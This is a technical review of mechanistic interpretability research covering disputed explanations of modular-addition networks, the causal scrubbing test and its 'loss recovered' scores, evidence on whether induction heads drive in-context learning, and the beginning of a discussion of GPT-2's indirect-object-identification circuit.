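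The results do seem to rule out a Clock in which attention finishes adding the angles before the ReLU layer. Zhong and colleagues described this version, with multiplication by attention as a crucial step. Nanda and colleagues said only that the network computes the sum "in the attention and MLP layers", and they measured cos(w(a + b)) after ReLU, not before it.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also contrast their simple neurons with the earlier finding that neurons contain products of two waves. The two findings are compatible because theirs describes neurons before ReLU and the earlier one describes them afterwards. Applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of them, which is how numerical integration works.

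The reanalysis did not include Nanda and colleagues' own network, which had a modulus of 113. That network was trained on only 30% of the pairs, compared with 90% for the new networks, and under much stronger pressure to keep its weights small. Its attention could have done more of the computation. But only two of its heads multiplied, so it too is unlikely to have computed a complete Clock before the ReLU layer.

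The circles and frequencies are in much less doubt. All the later accounts use them, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That may be slightly overstated, since many of Zhong and colleagues' networks had no circles. The formula for the logits is also well supported in networks with learned attention.

The error in Nanda and colleagues' explanation therefore seems to be partial. They had a mechanism sketch, in which "the attention and MLP layers" was a placeholder for the part they hadn't explained, and they were wrong to call it full reverse engineering. The error in Zhong and colleagues' Clock is fundamental, at least in the networks examined so far, because the correction replaces the step that combines the inputs.

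### The same algorithm at which level?

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail a description includes.

| Level of description | Learned attention | Constant attention | Side-by-side embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | a + b, modulo 59 | the same | the same |
| Overall plan | circles at several frequencies, whose contributions to the logits add up | the same | the same |
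| What reaches the ReLU layer | mostly a disc, with products in some neurons | a disc | a torus |
| Does the correct logit depend on a − b? | weakly, in the published network | strongly, in the published network | hardly at all |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count even the torus as the same algorithm, because a disc is a linear projection of a torus: adding the coordinates of the two points gives the disc. But the Clock's circle is also a function of the torus, though a nonlinear one, so treating the torus and disc as equivalent while excluding the circle depends on how much weight one gives to linearity.

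The projection discards information, so pairs on opposite sides of the circle are hard for a disc but not for a torus. Someone who knows only the overall plan could predict that removing a frequency will do damage, but not that a network left with one circle will fail on pairs such as 0 and 29. Predicting that failure requires treating the disc and the torus as different mechanisms, though they can count as one when predicting how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus.

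Fixing every attention weight in Nanda and colleagues' original network at one half, roughly its average, could test the disputed step more directly, because the heads could no longer multiply. If their multiplication matters, the parts of the logits at frequencies 35 and 52 should weaken much more than those at 14, 41 and 42. If the ReLU layer performs nearly all of the disputed step, all five parts should survive.

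## What does it mean to recover 35% or 89% of a model's loss?

The teams that studied permutations and modular addition each designed their own tests, so it is hard to compare how much their explanations got right. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed a common test. The group wanted a procedure that researchers could apply almost mechanically to nearly any explanation of a network. The test produces a percentage called loss recovered, and at least one of its inventors later admitted being confused about what the percentage means.

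### Making every permitted swap

The researcher first writes the explanation as a graph. Its nodes are simple features and its arrows show which features depend on which. She then matches each node to a part of the network, and any part without a match counts as unimportant.

In Redwood Research's example, a network reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is, while the third number and component C don't matter. If this is right, replacing A's activation with its activation on any other input that gives the same answer about the first number should not hurt the network's performance. C's activation can come from any input.

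Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once, working backwards from the output. To run the scrubbed network on (5, 6, 7):

1. For D, pick a random input that also has a number above 3 in one of the first two places, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, pick one that agrees about the second, such as (1, 3, 6).
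3. For the unimportant parts, pick inputs completely at random.
4. Run the network on this patchwork and compare its output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

Averaging over many inputs gives the scrubbed loss.

The mistaken account of Network B, that it adds a difference to *a*, would fail this test. Suppose we match *a* to B's midpoint term and the difference to its ReLU units. For the input (3, 7), under this account, we can take the midpoint from any input with *a* = 3, such as (3, 9), where the midpoint is 6. The ReLU units still contribute 2, so the output is 8 instead of 7.

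Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the same team's write-up in a single document, turn the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (randomised loss − original loss)

The randomised loss is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. A score of 0% therefore means the scrubbed model does no better than if its outputs were unrelated to its inputs, and 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged. The score can be negative or above 100%, and Chan and colleagues warn that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

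It's easy to score 100% by claiming very little. The hypothesis "this network outputs the larger number" permits only swaps between inputs with the same larger number, so Networks A and B would both score 100%. A percentage is informative only if you also know how specific the hypothesis was.

### Induction heads, from 35% to 89%

The team tried the method on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. (Whether such heads explain how models learn from their context is a separate question.)

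An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, attends most where they match, and copies a value from there. Suppose the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just read "urs" for the second time. In the usual explanation, a first-layer head has already copied each token to the position after it, so the key at the earlier "ley" contains "urs". The query matches that key, so the induction head copies "ley".

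The naive hypothesis was that the queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and that the keys depend only on what one "previous-token head" brings from the position before. This hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss.

The researchers set 0% by giving the two induction heads an unrelated text and leaving the rest of the model alone. The formula above sets it by shuffling the model's outputs. Changing the heads' input raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, measured only after tokens for which induction tends to help. Recovering 35% of that 0.053 gap means a loss of about 0.194, and recovering 89% means a loss of about 0.166.

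They then changed the hypothesis step by step. The table shows the percentage of the loss recovered when they scrubbed only the queries, keys or values, and when they scrubbed all three.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from the unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
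| Let queries and keys use three successive tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Scrub them again, but treat three as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Give the previous-token head two modes | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first change accounted for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current token, which alters that token's representation in a predictable way. The second let a match on several tokens, such as "D" and "urs" together, count for more than a match on one.

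Three of the four heads left unscrubbed mostly attend to copies of the current token anywhere in the text. In the first layer, all copies of a token look the same, so attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the token itself. The researchers therefore replaced "run these heads in full" with a simpler claim, accepting a fall in recovered loss from 91% to 86% to make the hypothesis more specific. The last change dealt with the previous-token head, which behaves unusually in some places, such as after "a" or a curly quotation mark. The researchers treated all such places as one "atypical" group, which was crude but improved the result.

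By the definitions used so far, the naive account seems only partly wrong. The induction heads still use the previous token to find the right place and copy the token there, and the corrections mainly add routes for information to reach them. The account was weakest on the queries, since nearly half the gap reopened when they depended only on the current token. The team called the naive hypothesis "quite incorrect", which is fair if it was supposed to be complete. But when they described the experiment to some of the researchers who had published the original work on induction heads, those researchers guessed roughly the right percentages, so they evidently hadn't believed the hypothesis was complete.

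The 89% doesn't establish what the heads compute, because the refined hypothesis barely specifies it. Its graph is mostly the network's own graph with some connections removed. It shows that information from three successive tokens matters, but not that the head looks for a three-token match. This makes the hypothesis closer to a localisation claim than an algorithm claim. The score could be just as high if the heads used the same information in an unexpected way.

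### Worse than a constant guess

The other test case was a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the depth test requires that, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The string ")(" passes the count test but fails the depth test, because its last parenthesis is never closed.

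The researchers believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carried out the count test and head 2.1 the depth test. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. When they added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, the score rose to 93%. They noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing.

They then made finer claims about how the heads get their information. The combined hypothesis had a loss of 1.22. In a comment, one of the authors pointed out that this is worse than a constant guess. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, a model that always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of

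−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.573

The comment gives the combined hypothesis's score as 80% in one place and 72% in another. The original results, with a randomised loss of 4.30 and an original loss of 0.0003, settle it:

(4.30 − 1.22) ÷ (4.30 − 0.0003) = 72%

By the same formula, the constant guess recovers 87%. The last column of this table recalculates the scores with the constant guess as zero.

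| Hypothesis or comparison | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered, shuffled outputs as zero | Recovered, constant guess as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heads test count and depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| The same, with the opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Finer claims about the count test | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Finer claims about the depth test | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
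| All finer claims together | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

The shuffled outputs do so badly because the model is nearly always very confident, and a confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes, and someone who knew nothing about that would treat its inputs and outputs as unrelated. The choice is reasonable, but it puts explanations of different quality close together at the top of the scale. A score of 88% is barely better than a constant guess, so the difference between 88% and 93% matters more than it appears to.

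The author who made the comparison still found the 72% meaningful. Scrubbing leaves the model's confidence intact, so its mistakes raise the loss more than those of a less confident constant guess. He expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to make them less confident would bring its loss well below the constant guess's. The scrubbed model's 82% accuracy gives this some support, since always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%, but the improvement closes only 31% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the project, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

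The score is low partly because scrubbing magnifies small errors. To test the finer claims about depth, the algorithm drew a separate input for every position in the string, and the combined hypothesis used up to 51 inputs at once. Head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position, so one input that shows a sign of imbalance is enough to make it reject a balanced string. With the simplest version of the depth claim, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61, even though the overall score was 77%.

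More surprisingly, the score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers made this version more specific by splitting the information at each position into several terms. Each term came from a different input, which diluted the stray signs of imbalance. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because a hypothesis that lets the terms come from different inputs also lets them come from the same one, which would return the score to 77%.

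### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial programs whose workings are known exactly. The method often does well. For a program that adds four digits in a certain order, the researchers scored all 24 possible orders. The correct order had a loss of zero, as did any order that gives the same intermediate sums. The loss rose as more of the intermediate sums were wrong.

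But a false hypothesis can also get a perfect score. Suppose a program should output the sum of a list whose last entry is always 1 or −1, but it mistakenly adds 2 to the sum, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry. To test this, scrubbing replaces that entry with 1 or −1 at random, which leaves the average error at 2.

| Real last entry | Entry after scrubbing | Error |
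|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, although the output is different half the time. Swaps that correct the program's mistake cancel out swaps that make it worse. This can happen only because the program already makes mistakes, so *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* advises particular caution with models that do poorly on the task. The result also depends on the choice of loss. With squared errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6 and expose the false hypothesis.

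Scrubbing can even make a model look better than it is. In another of the Redwood team's examples, a model is asked to guess one bit of a scrambled number that it can't unscramble. In easy rounds, it wins 2 points for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds, it wins 10 or loses 20. It can also pass in any round and score 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and pass in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points a round if the two kinds are equally common.

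Suppose someone claims that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces each hard input with one that supposedly has the same output. Half the time, the replacement is an easy input on which the model happened to output the bit that is correct for the hard one. The scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points a round, over ten times the real model's average, because scrubbing under this false hypothesis uses the correct answers to choose the replacements.

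A more basic limit is that causal scrubbing doesn't test how a node computes its output. If a single node stands for "sorts the list", any sorting algorithm will pass. One of the method's developers replied that this is a problem only for coarse hypotheses, since a graph with a node for each step of one sorting algorithm should fail on a network that uses another. *Practical Pitfalls* largely agrees, but warns that people can easily forget this limit when a function has one obvious algorithm. They could also forget it with "multiplies the matrices" in the permutation networks. If a whole ReLU layer is one node, how the layer produces its result goes untested.

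The method also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. If Paris and France are always mentioned in the same texts, a Paris detector and a France detector permit the same swaps. Redwood Research calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partially correct.

### Comparing losses or comparing outputs

Several commenters asked why the method compares average losses instead of comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's. Comparing outputs would catch the false claim about the list program. Averaging the size of the change in loss on each example would also catch it, since that average is 1 for the list program.

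One author replied that an explanation would then have to account for every random quirk in the outputs. A network may store several features in the same neurons, which causes interference that looks like noise. If you want to know why a model does well on average, and whether it will keep doing well on new data, you may not want to penalize an explanation for leaving out that noise.

A commenter objected that a mechanism that doesn't change the average on one set of inputs may matter a great deal on another. A leftover memorised circuit might do no net harm on the test data but ruin the model's performance elsewhere. This seems right when the goal is to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which is where Olah and others most want explanations to hold. But it is a reason to report both comparisons, since we can't tell from a large difference in outputs alone whether the explanation missed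 noise or something important.

Matching outputs isn't sufficient either. Another author made this point with a model much like the earlier one that contained two cancelling copies of Network A.

Redwood Research hoped to deal with many of these failures by letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would expose the trick with the hard rounds, but it would not help with the list program, whose average error stays at 2 however the adversary groups the inputs. A stricter version lets the adversary choose the worst swap that the hypothesis permits. She could then raise the list program's average error to 3 by always replacing the last entry with 1.

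The team had no general method for handling adversaries who want to divide the network in a way that doesn't fit the original graph. They also did not expect any efficient procedure to reject every false explanation. One of them later wished they had presented causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction fails, that is evidence against the hypothesis, but a true prediction can still follow from a false hypothesis.

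### Reading a percentage

A few months after publication, one author said he didn't really know whether the scores were good or bad. A score of 95% would have made him sympathetic to the view that an explanation was basically correct. Given the actual scores, he thought the explanations might be good enough to help make AI systems safe, or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

Researchers could remove some of this uncertainty by always reporting a few other numbers. The original, scrubbed and baseline losses show how large the gap is, which was only 0.053 for the induction heads. The accuracy and the loss of the best constant guess would have changed how most people read the parenthesis results. The change in loss on individual examples shows whether increases on some cancel decreases on others, and the difference in outputs shows whether the scrubbed model behaves like the original or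 only does equally well. Separate scores for each part of a hypothesis show where it fails, as they did with the queries. It also helps to know how many parts of the network the hypothesis assigns a feature to, and how many it only lists as connected.

None of these numbers is enough to tell whether an explanation's error is partial or fundamental. An explanation that gets the main steps right can score badly because small mistakes add up, and a false one can score 100%. The same author suggested using loss recovered to search for explanations, but judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms the model might be using.

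### What came of the method

Buck Shlegeris, who was on the team and wrote the skip-trigram counterexample, later reviewed the work in a comment. He still considered the measure by far the most reasonable one available, but said there had been little follow-up. He thought people avoided the method because it was moderately annoying to implement, it made their explanations look bad, and the field wasn't very focused on checking whether explanations are faithful. His own group gave up interpretability research partly because of the low scores. He doubted that anyone would find very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones, so he recommended testing methods on practical tasks instead.

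Another participant thought this understated the method's influence, at least on small models. He had written his own version to check the work on modular addition, and reported that the explanation held up quite well. But he didn't say how finely he had divided the network, and a graph that treated the disputed step, combining the two inputs, as one node would have passed whether or not the explanation of that step was right.

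Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, an automated search for the parts of a model that matter for a task. One of ACDC's authors saw the two as complementary, since ACDC could help researchers form a hypothesis and causal scrubbing could test it.

The closest alternative is causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It also involves swapping activations between inputs. In causal scrubbing, researchers make swaps that should leave performance unchanged. With causal abstraction, they can also make swaps that should change the output, and check whether it changes as the explanation predicts. The interventions that exposed the mistaken account of Network B worked this way.

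## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

The causal scrubbing experiments tested what two induction heads do in a small model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much bigger proposal that heads like these are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect", but others have since repeated the claim with fewer reservations. For instance, *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) treats a later ablation study as having corroborated it.

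### Two measures with one name

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a good language model continues with "Cairo". Researchers call this few-shot learning because the examples in the prompt show the model what to do. They measure it by how often the model answers such prompts correctly.

The other common measure needs no tasks. In ordinary text, later tokens are usually easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more context. The token-loss difference is

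loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

averaged over many texts. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (using geometric averages).

Olsson and colleagues discussed both measures and chose the token-loss difference because it didn't depend on which tasks they picked. They acknowledged that it doesn't isolate a particular behaviour, but believed that, on average, it correlates with performance on specific tasks.

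The difference can also change in odd ways. In their small models, ablating most of the other heads raised it. They explained that a model can predict some tokens either in the normal way or from the context, so damaging normal prediction leaves more for the context to contribute.

### Match and copy

As in the "Dursley" example, an induction head can match and copy only if a head in an earlier layer has added the previous token to each key. Standard transformers therefore need at least two layers to have induction heads.

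Tracing this circuit through the weights is feasible in a tiny model but very hard in a large one with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave a model a sequence of random tokens, which it can't predict from its knowledge of language, and then repeated the sequence. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

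This test shows that a head can copy, but most in-context learning isn't literal copying. So the hypothesis also needs a "fuzzy" version of the operation, in which the head finds earlier text similar to the current token and promotes something similar to what followed that text. A head that did this could help translate a sentence by finding each word's counterpart in the other language.

### Six arguments and their grades

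The case began with the observation that induction heads formed in the same short period in which models with two or more layers acquired most of their token-loss difference. This happened early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference stayed small.

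To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key = s × own key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

Each head has its own s, a value between 0 and 1 that is set during training. The mixing does what the earlier head did, so one layer should now be enough. One-layer models did acquire the token-loss difference, and deeper models acquired it sooner than before.

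The most direct evidence came from ablations. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

For those, they offered examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that passed the random-token test and also attended to the corresponding words in translated text. Another head put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier lines in an invented classification task. They also argued that the mechanism they understood in small models could naturally extend to fuzzy matching. Many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, so they reasoned that the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

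They graded the combined evidence themselves:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

These grades seem fair for the measure used, except that "medium" is perhaps too high for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. A few heads can do abstract matching, but that doesn't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on it.

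### Removing the heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked every head by its prefix-matching score on random tokens and replaced the activations of the top 1% or 3% with averages from unrelated text. In Llama-3-8B, 3% is about 31 of the 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

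Most of their tasks used made-up labels. In one, the correct label was "Foo" for letters in a repeating pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" for random letters. In another, a fruit paired with an animal ("grape shark") was "Foo" and a piece of furniture paired with a profession ("couch soldier") was "Bar". When the question was "mango shark", the examples never included "mango monkey", so matching exact words wouldn't help.

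They also tried a more specific intervention, attention knockout, which left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. At the colon after the question, for example, the heads could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, or 20 for the version with four labels. Each intervention affects 3% of the heads.

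| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Attention pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
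| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 41.3% | 37.4% | 73.1% |

With two labels, guessing would get 50% right, so Llama lost nearly all its ability to recognise repeated letters. Results on standard language tasks were similar but less uniform. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, ablating induction heads equal to 1% of Llama's total removed 63.8% of the benefit of having examples, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. On a sentiment test, ablating induction heads removed 113% of the benefit, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On a hate-speech test, ablating induction heads did no more damage than ablating random ones.

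These are large effects in models that people use. But the knockout is weaker evidence about the algorithm than it looks, because a head that can't attend to the labels can't use them in any way, including copying. In InternLM2, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova took this to mean that the heads depend on the pattern. Another possibility is that a blocked head does active harm, because its attention has to go somewhere and it then copies irrelevant information.

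Crosbie and Shutova also pointed out that ablating induction heads can't show that they are the only mechanism involved.

### Heads that carry the task

In 2024, Todd and colleagues described a different mechanism. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) illustrates it with antonyms. When a prompt contains "hot: cold, fast: slow", a small set of heads writes vectors whose sum represents the task. Adding this sum, called a function vector, to the residual stream on the bare prompt "good:" makes the model answer "bad". That prompt contains no earlier "good" for an induction head to match and no "bad" for it to copy.

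In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's activation with its average on intact examples of the task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the model's output for the correct answer.

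The top 2% of heads by function-vector score were mostly not the top 2% by induction score. The two sets had no overlap in seven of the models and 5% to 15% overlap in the others. But the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa, so ablating many induction heads will probably remove some function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by skipping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and skipping the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, the two ablations reduced accuracy about equally.

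The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on the induction heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Few-shot accuracy also kept rising through training, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found that the token-loss difference stopped rising early, so the token-loss difference isn't a good substitute for few-shot accuracy.

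Yin and Steinhardt's comparison is somewhat uneven because they chose induction heads by where they attend in random text, but function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, which is close to what the ablations then measured. They used different tasks for choosing and testing, so they didn't simply fit the heads to the test. Still, the result is better evidence for a localisation claim than for an algorithm claim. "These heads encode the task" is a mechanism sketch until someone explains how the heads derive the task from the examples. Ablating only the purest induction heads could also understate their role if the remaining function-vector heads can do some induction in their place.

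*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in three new models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. One was a standard model, one grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. But both measures depended more on induction heads in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, so how much these heads matter depends partly on how developers build the model.

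Kapl and colleagues also measured the loss at each position after ablating 9% of heads. In the standard model, ablating function-vector heads raised the loss more than ablating induction heads did, even at late tokens. This doesn't contradict the result for the token-loss difference, because that measure depends on how the added loss is distributed across positions. If ablating one set of heads adds 0.5 to the loss at both the 50th and 500th tokens, the difference doesn't change. If ablating another set adds 0.1 at the 50th and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.2, even though the model predicts both tokens better than it does after the first ablation. "Better prediction of later tokens" is therefore ambiguous too, since it can mean a lower loss on those tokens or a larger drop in loss from early tokens to late ones.

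### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads might also help few-shot learning develop during training. In the seven Pythia models, whose training checkpoints are public, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Several function-vector heads began with high induction scores and later lost them, but no head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that learning induction first helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

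Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did something close to this. They trained a billion-parameter model but left out of the loss every token that it could have predicted by continuing an earlier matching pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. At step 5,000, the model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a standard model. A model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random did about as well as the standard model.

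They then tested both models on 34 tasks in which, as with naming capitals, the model has to produce the answer itself. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that prevented this.

| Tasks | Standard model | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34, answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
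| Three sentence-level tasks | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| The same three, answer never among the examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Few-shot learning still worked on average, and the function-vector heads remained. The model that had learned not to copy may have had an unfair advantage when the answer was never among the examples, since avoiding repetition helps there. But the standard model's fall from 39.2% to 4.7% shows that a seemingly abstract skill can depend heavily on copying a label. In all of Crosbie and Shutova's invented tasks, the model could copy the label from the prompt, which may partly explain why they disagree with Yin and Steinhardt.

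The experiment makes it unlikely that few-shot learning can develop only after strong induction heads suddenly appear. It doesn't rule out that weaker induction heads help few-shot learning develop, because some prefix matching remained. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind, although Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in a larger model.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) argue for a closer link in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They identified the training texts that most affected induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML. Removing them made the heads form later, repeating them made the heads form earlier, and in-context learning shifted in the same direction. They call this direct causal evidence, but repetitive text might teach a model to use its context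 in other ways too. The experiment shows that the data affect both the heads and in-context learning, but it leaves open whether they affect the learning by changing the heads. The models are also about the size at which Yin and Steinhardt found the smallest difference between the two types of head.

### What remains of the account

Induction heads exist. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores of 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head.

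The claim that induction heads copy is also true, with qualifications. The match can involve more than the current token, as the scrubbing work showed when it raised its score from 35% to 89%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that an induction circuit can also blend evidence from longer and shorter matches, and that strict matching is the special case in which its attention weights are very large. A head can also attend to the right token without copying it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Şahin and colleagues' standard model, two made that token less likely. The explanation is only partly wrong on these points, since the basic steps of matching and copying remain.

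Induction heads also matter for some tasks, especially those that require information already in the prompt. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing these heads harmed few-shot recall of lists in order more than removing random heads did. Other components contribute too. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, but ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

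Whether induction heads account for *most* in-context learning depends on how in-context learning is defined. For few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, the claim seems to be wrong in models above a billion parameters. The error is fundamental because copying can't produce "Cairo" from a prompt that doesn't contain it, so a correction has to replace the copying step. Barez and colleagues write that the core principle of retrieving tokens after repeated matches still holds in larger models, which is reasonable for repeated text but not for these tasks.

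Function-vector heads might perform fuzzy induction, matching Egypt to Greece and retrieving "capital of" instead of "Athens". But many of these heads don't score highly on the random-token test, so calling them induction heads would mean giving up the definition that made the induction-head claim testable. A better approach would be to block attention only to the examples most like the question. Accuracy should fall sharply if the heads rely on fuzzy matching, but hold up if they use a general representation of the task, as long as other examples remain visible.

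Olsson and colleagues' claim holds up much better on the measure they chose. Their ablations support it in small attention-only models. In Şahin and colleagues' billion-parameter model, discouraging copying made the token-loss difference worsen during training instead of jumping up. The jump also disappeared from the standard model when they counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict. Nobody has shown the same for the largest models, and the narrowing gap that Yin and Steinhardt found is a reason not to assume it.

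## Can a circuit reproduce a model's answers by the wrong mechanism?

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers by the wrong mechanism. In a network small enough to search thoroughly, researchers found tens of thousands of explanations that passed the usual tests, and most of them contradicted one another. Language models are too large for such a search, and recent studies of their circuits have mostly found other problems. Some circuits are incomplete, and some scores change for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

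### A circuit for finding the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed one of the best-known circuits in a language model. The circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

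A person could solve it by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues' explanation of how GPT-2 small does something similar involves 26 of its 144 attention heads, in seven groups. (An earlier version of *Interpretability in the Wild* counted 28.) Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, list where each group acts, which gives roughly these steps:

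1. Previous-token heads act just after the first "John", and duplicate-token heads and induction heads act at the second. They supply the information that this name is a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") act at the end of the sentence. They use this information to change the queries of the name-mover heads, which then tend to avoid "John".
3. Name movers attend to the other name and raise its logit. Negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, and backup name movers take over some of the copying if someone ablates the main ones.

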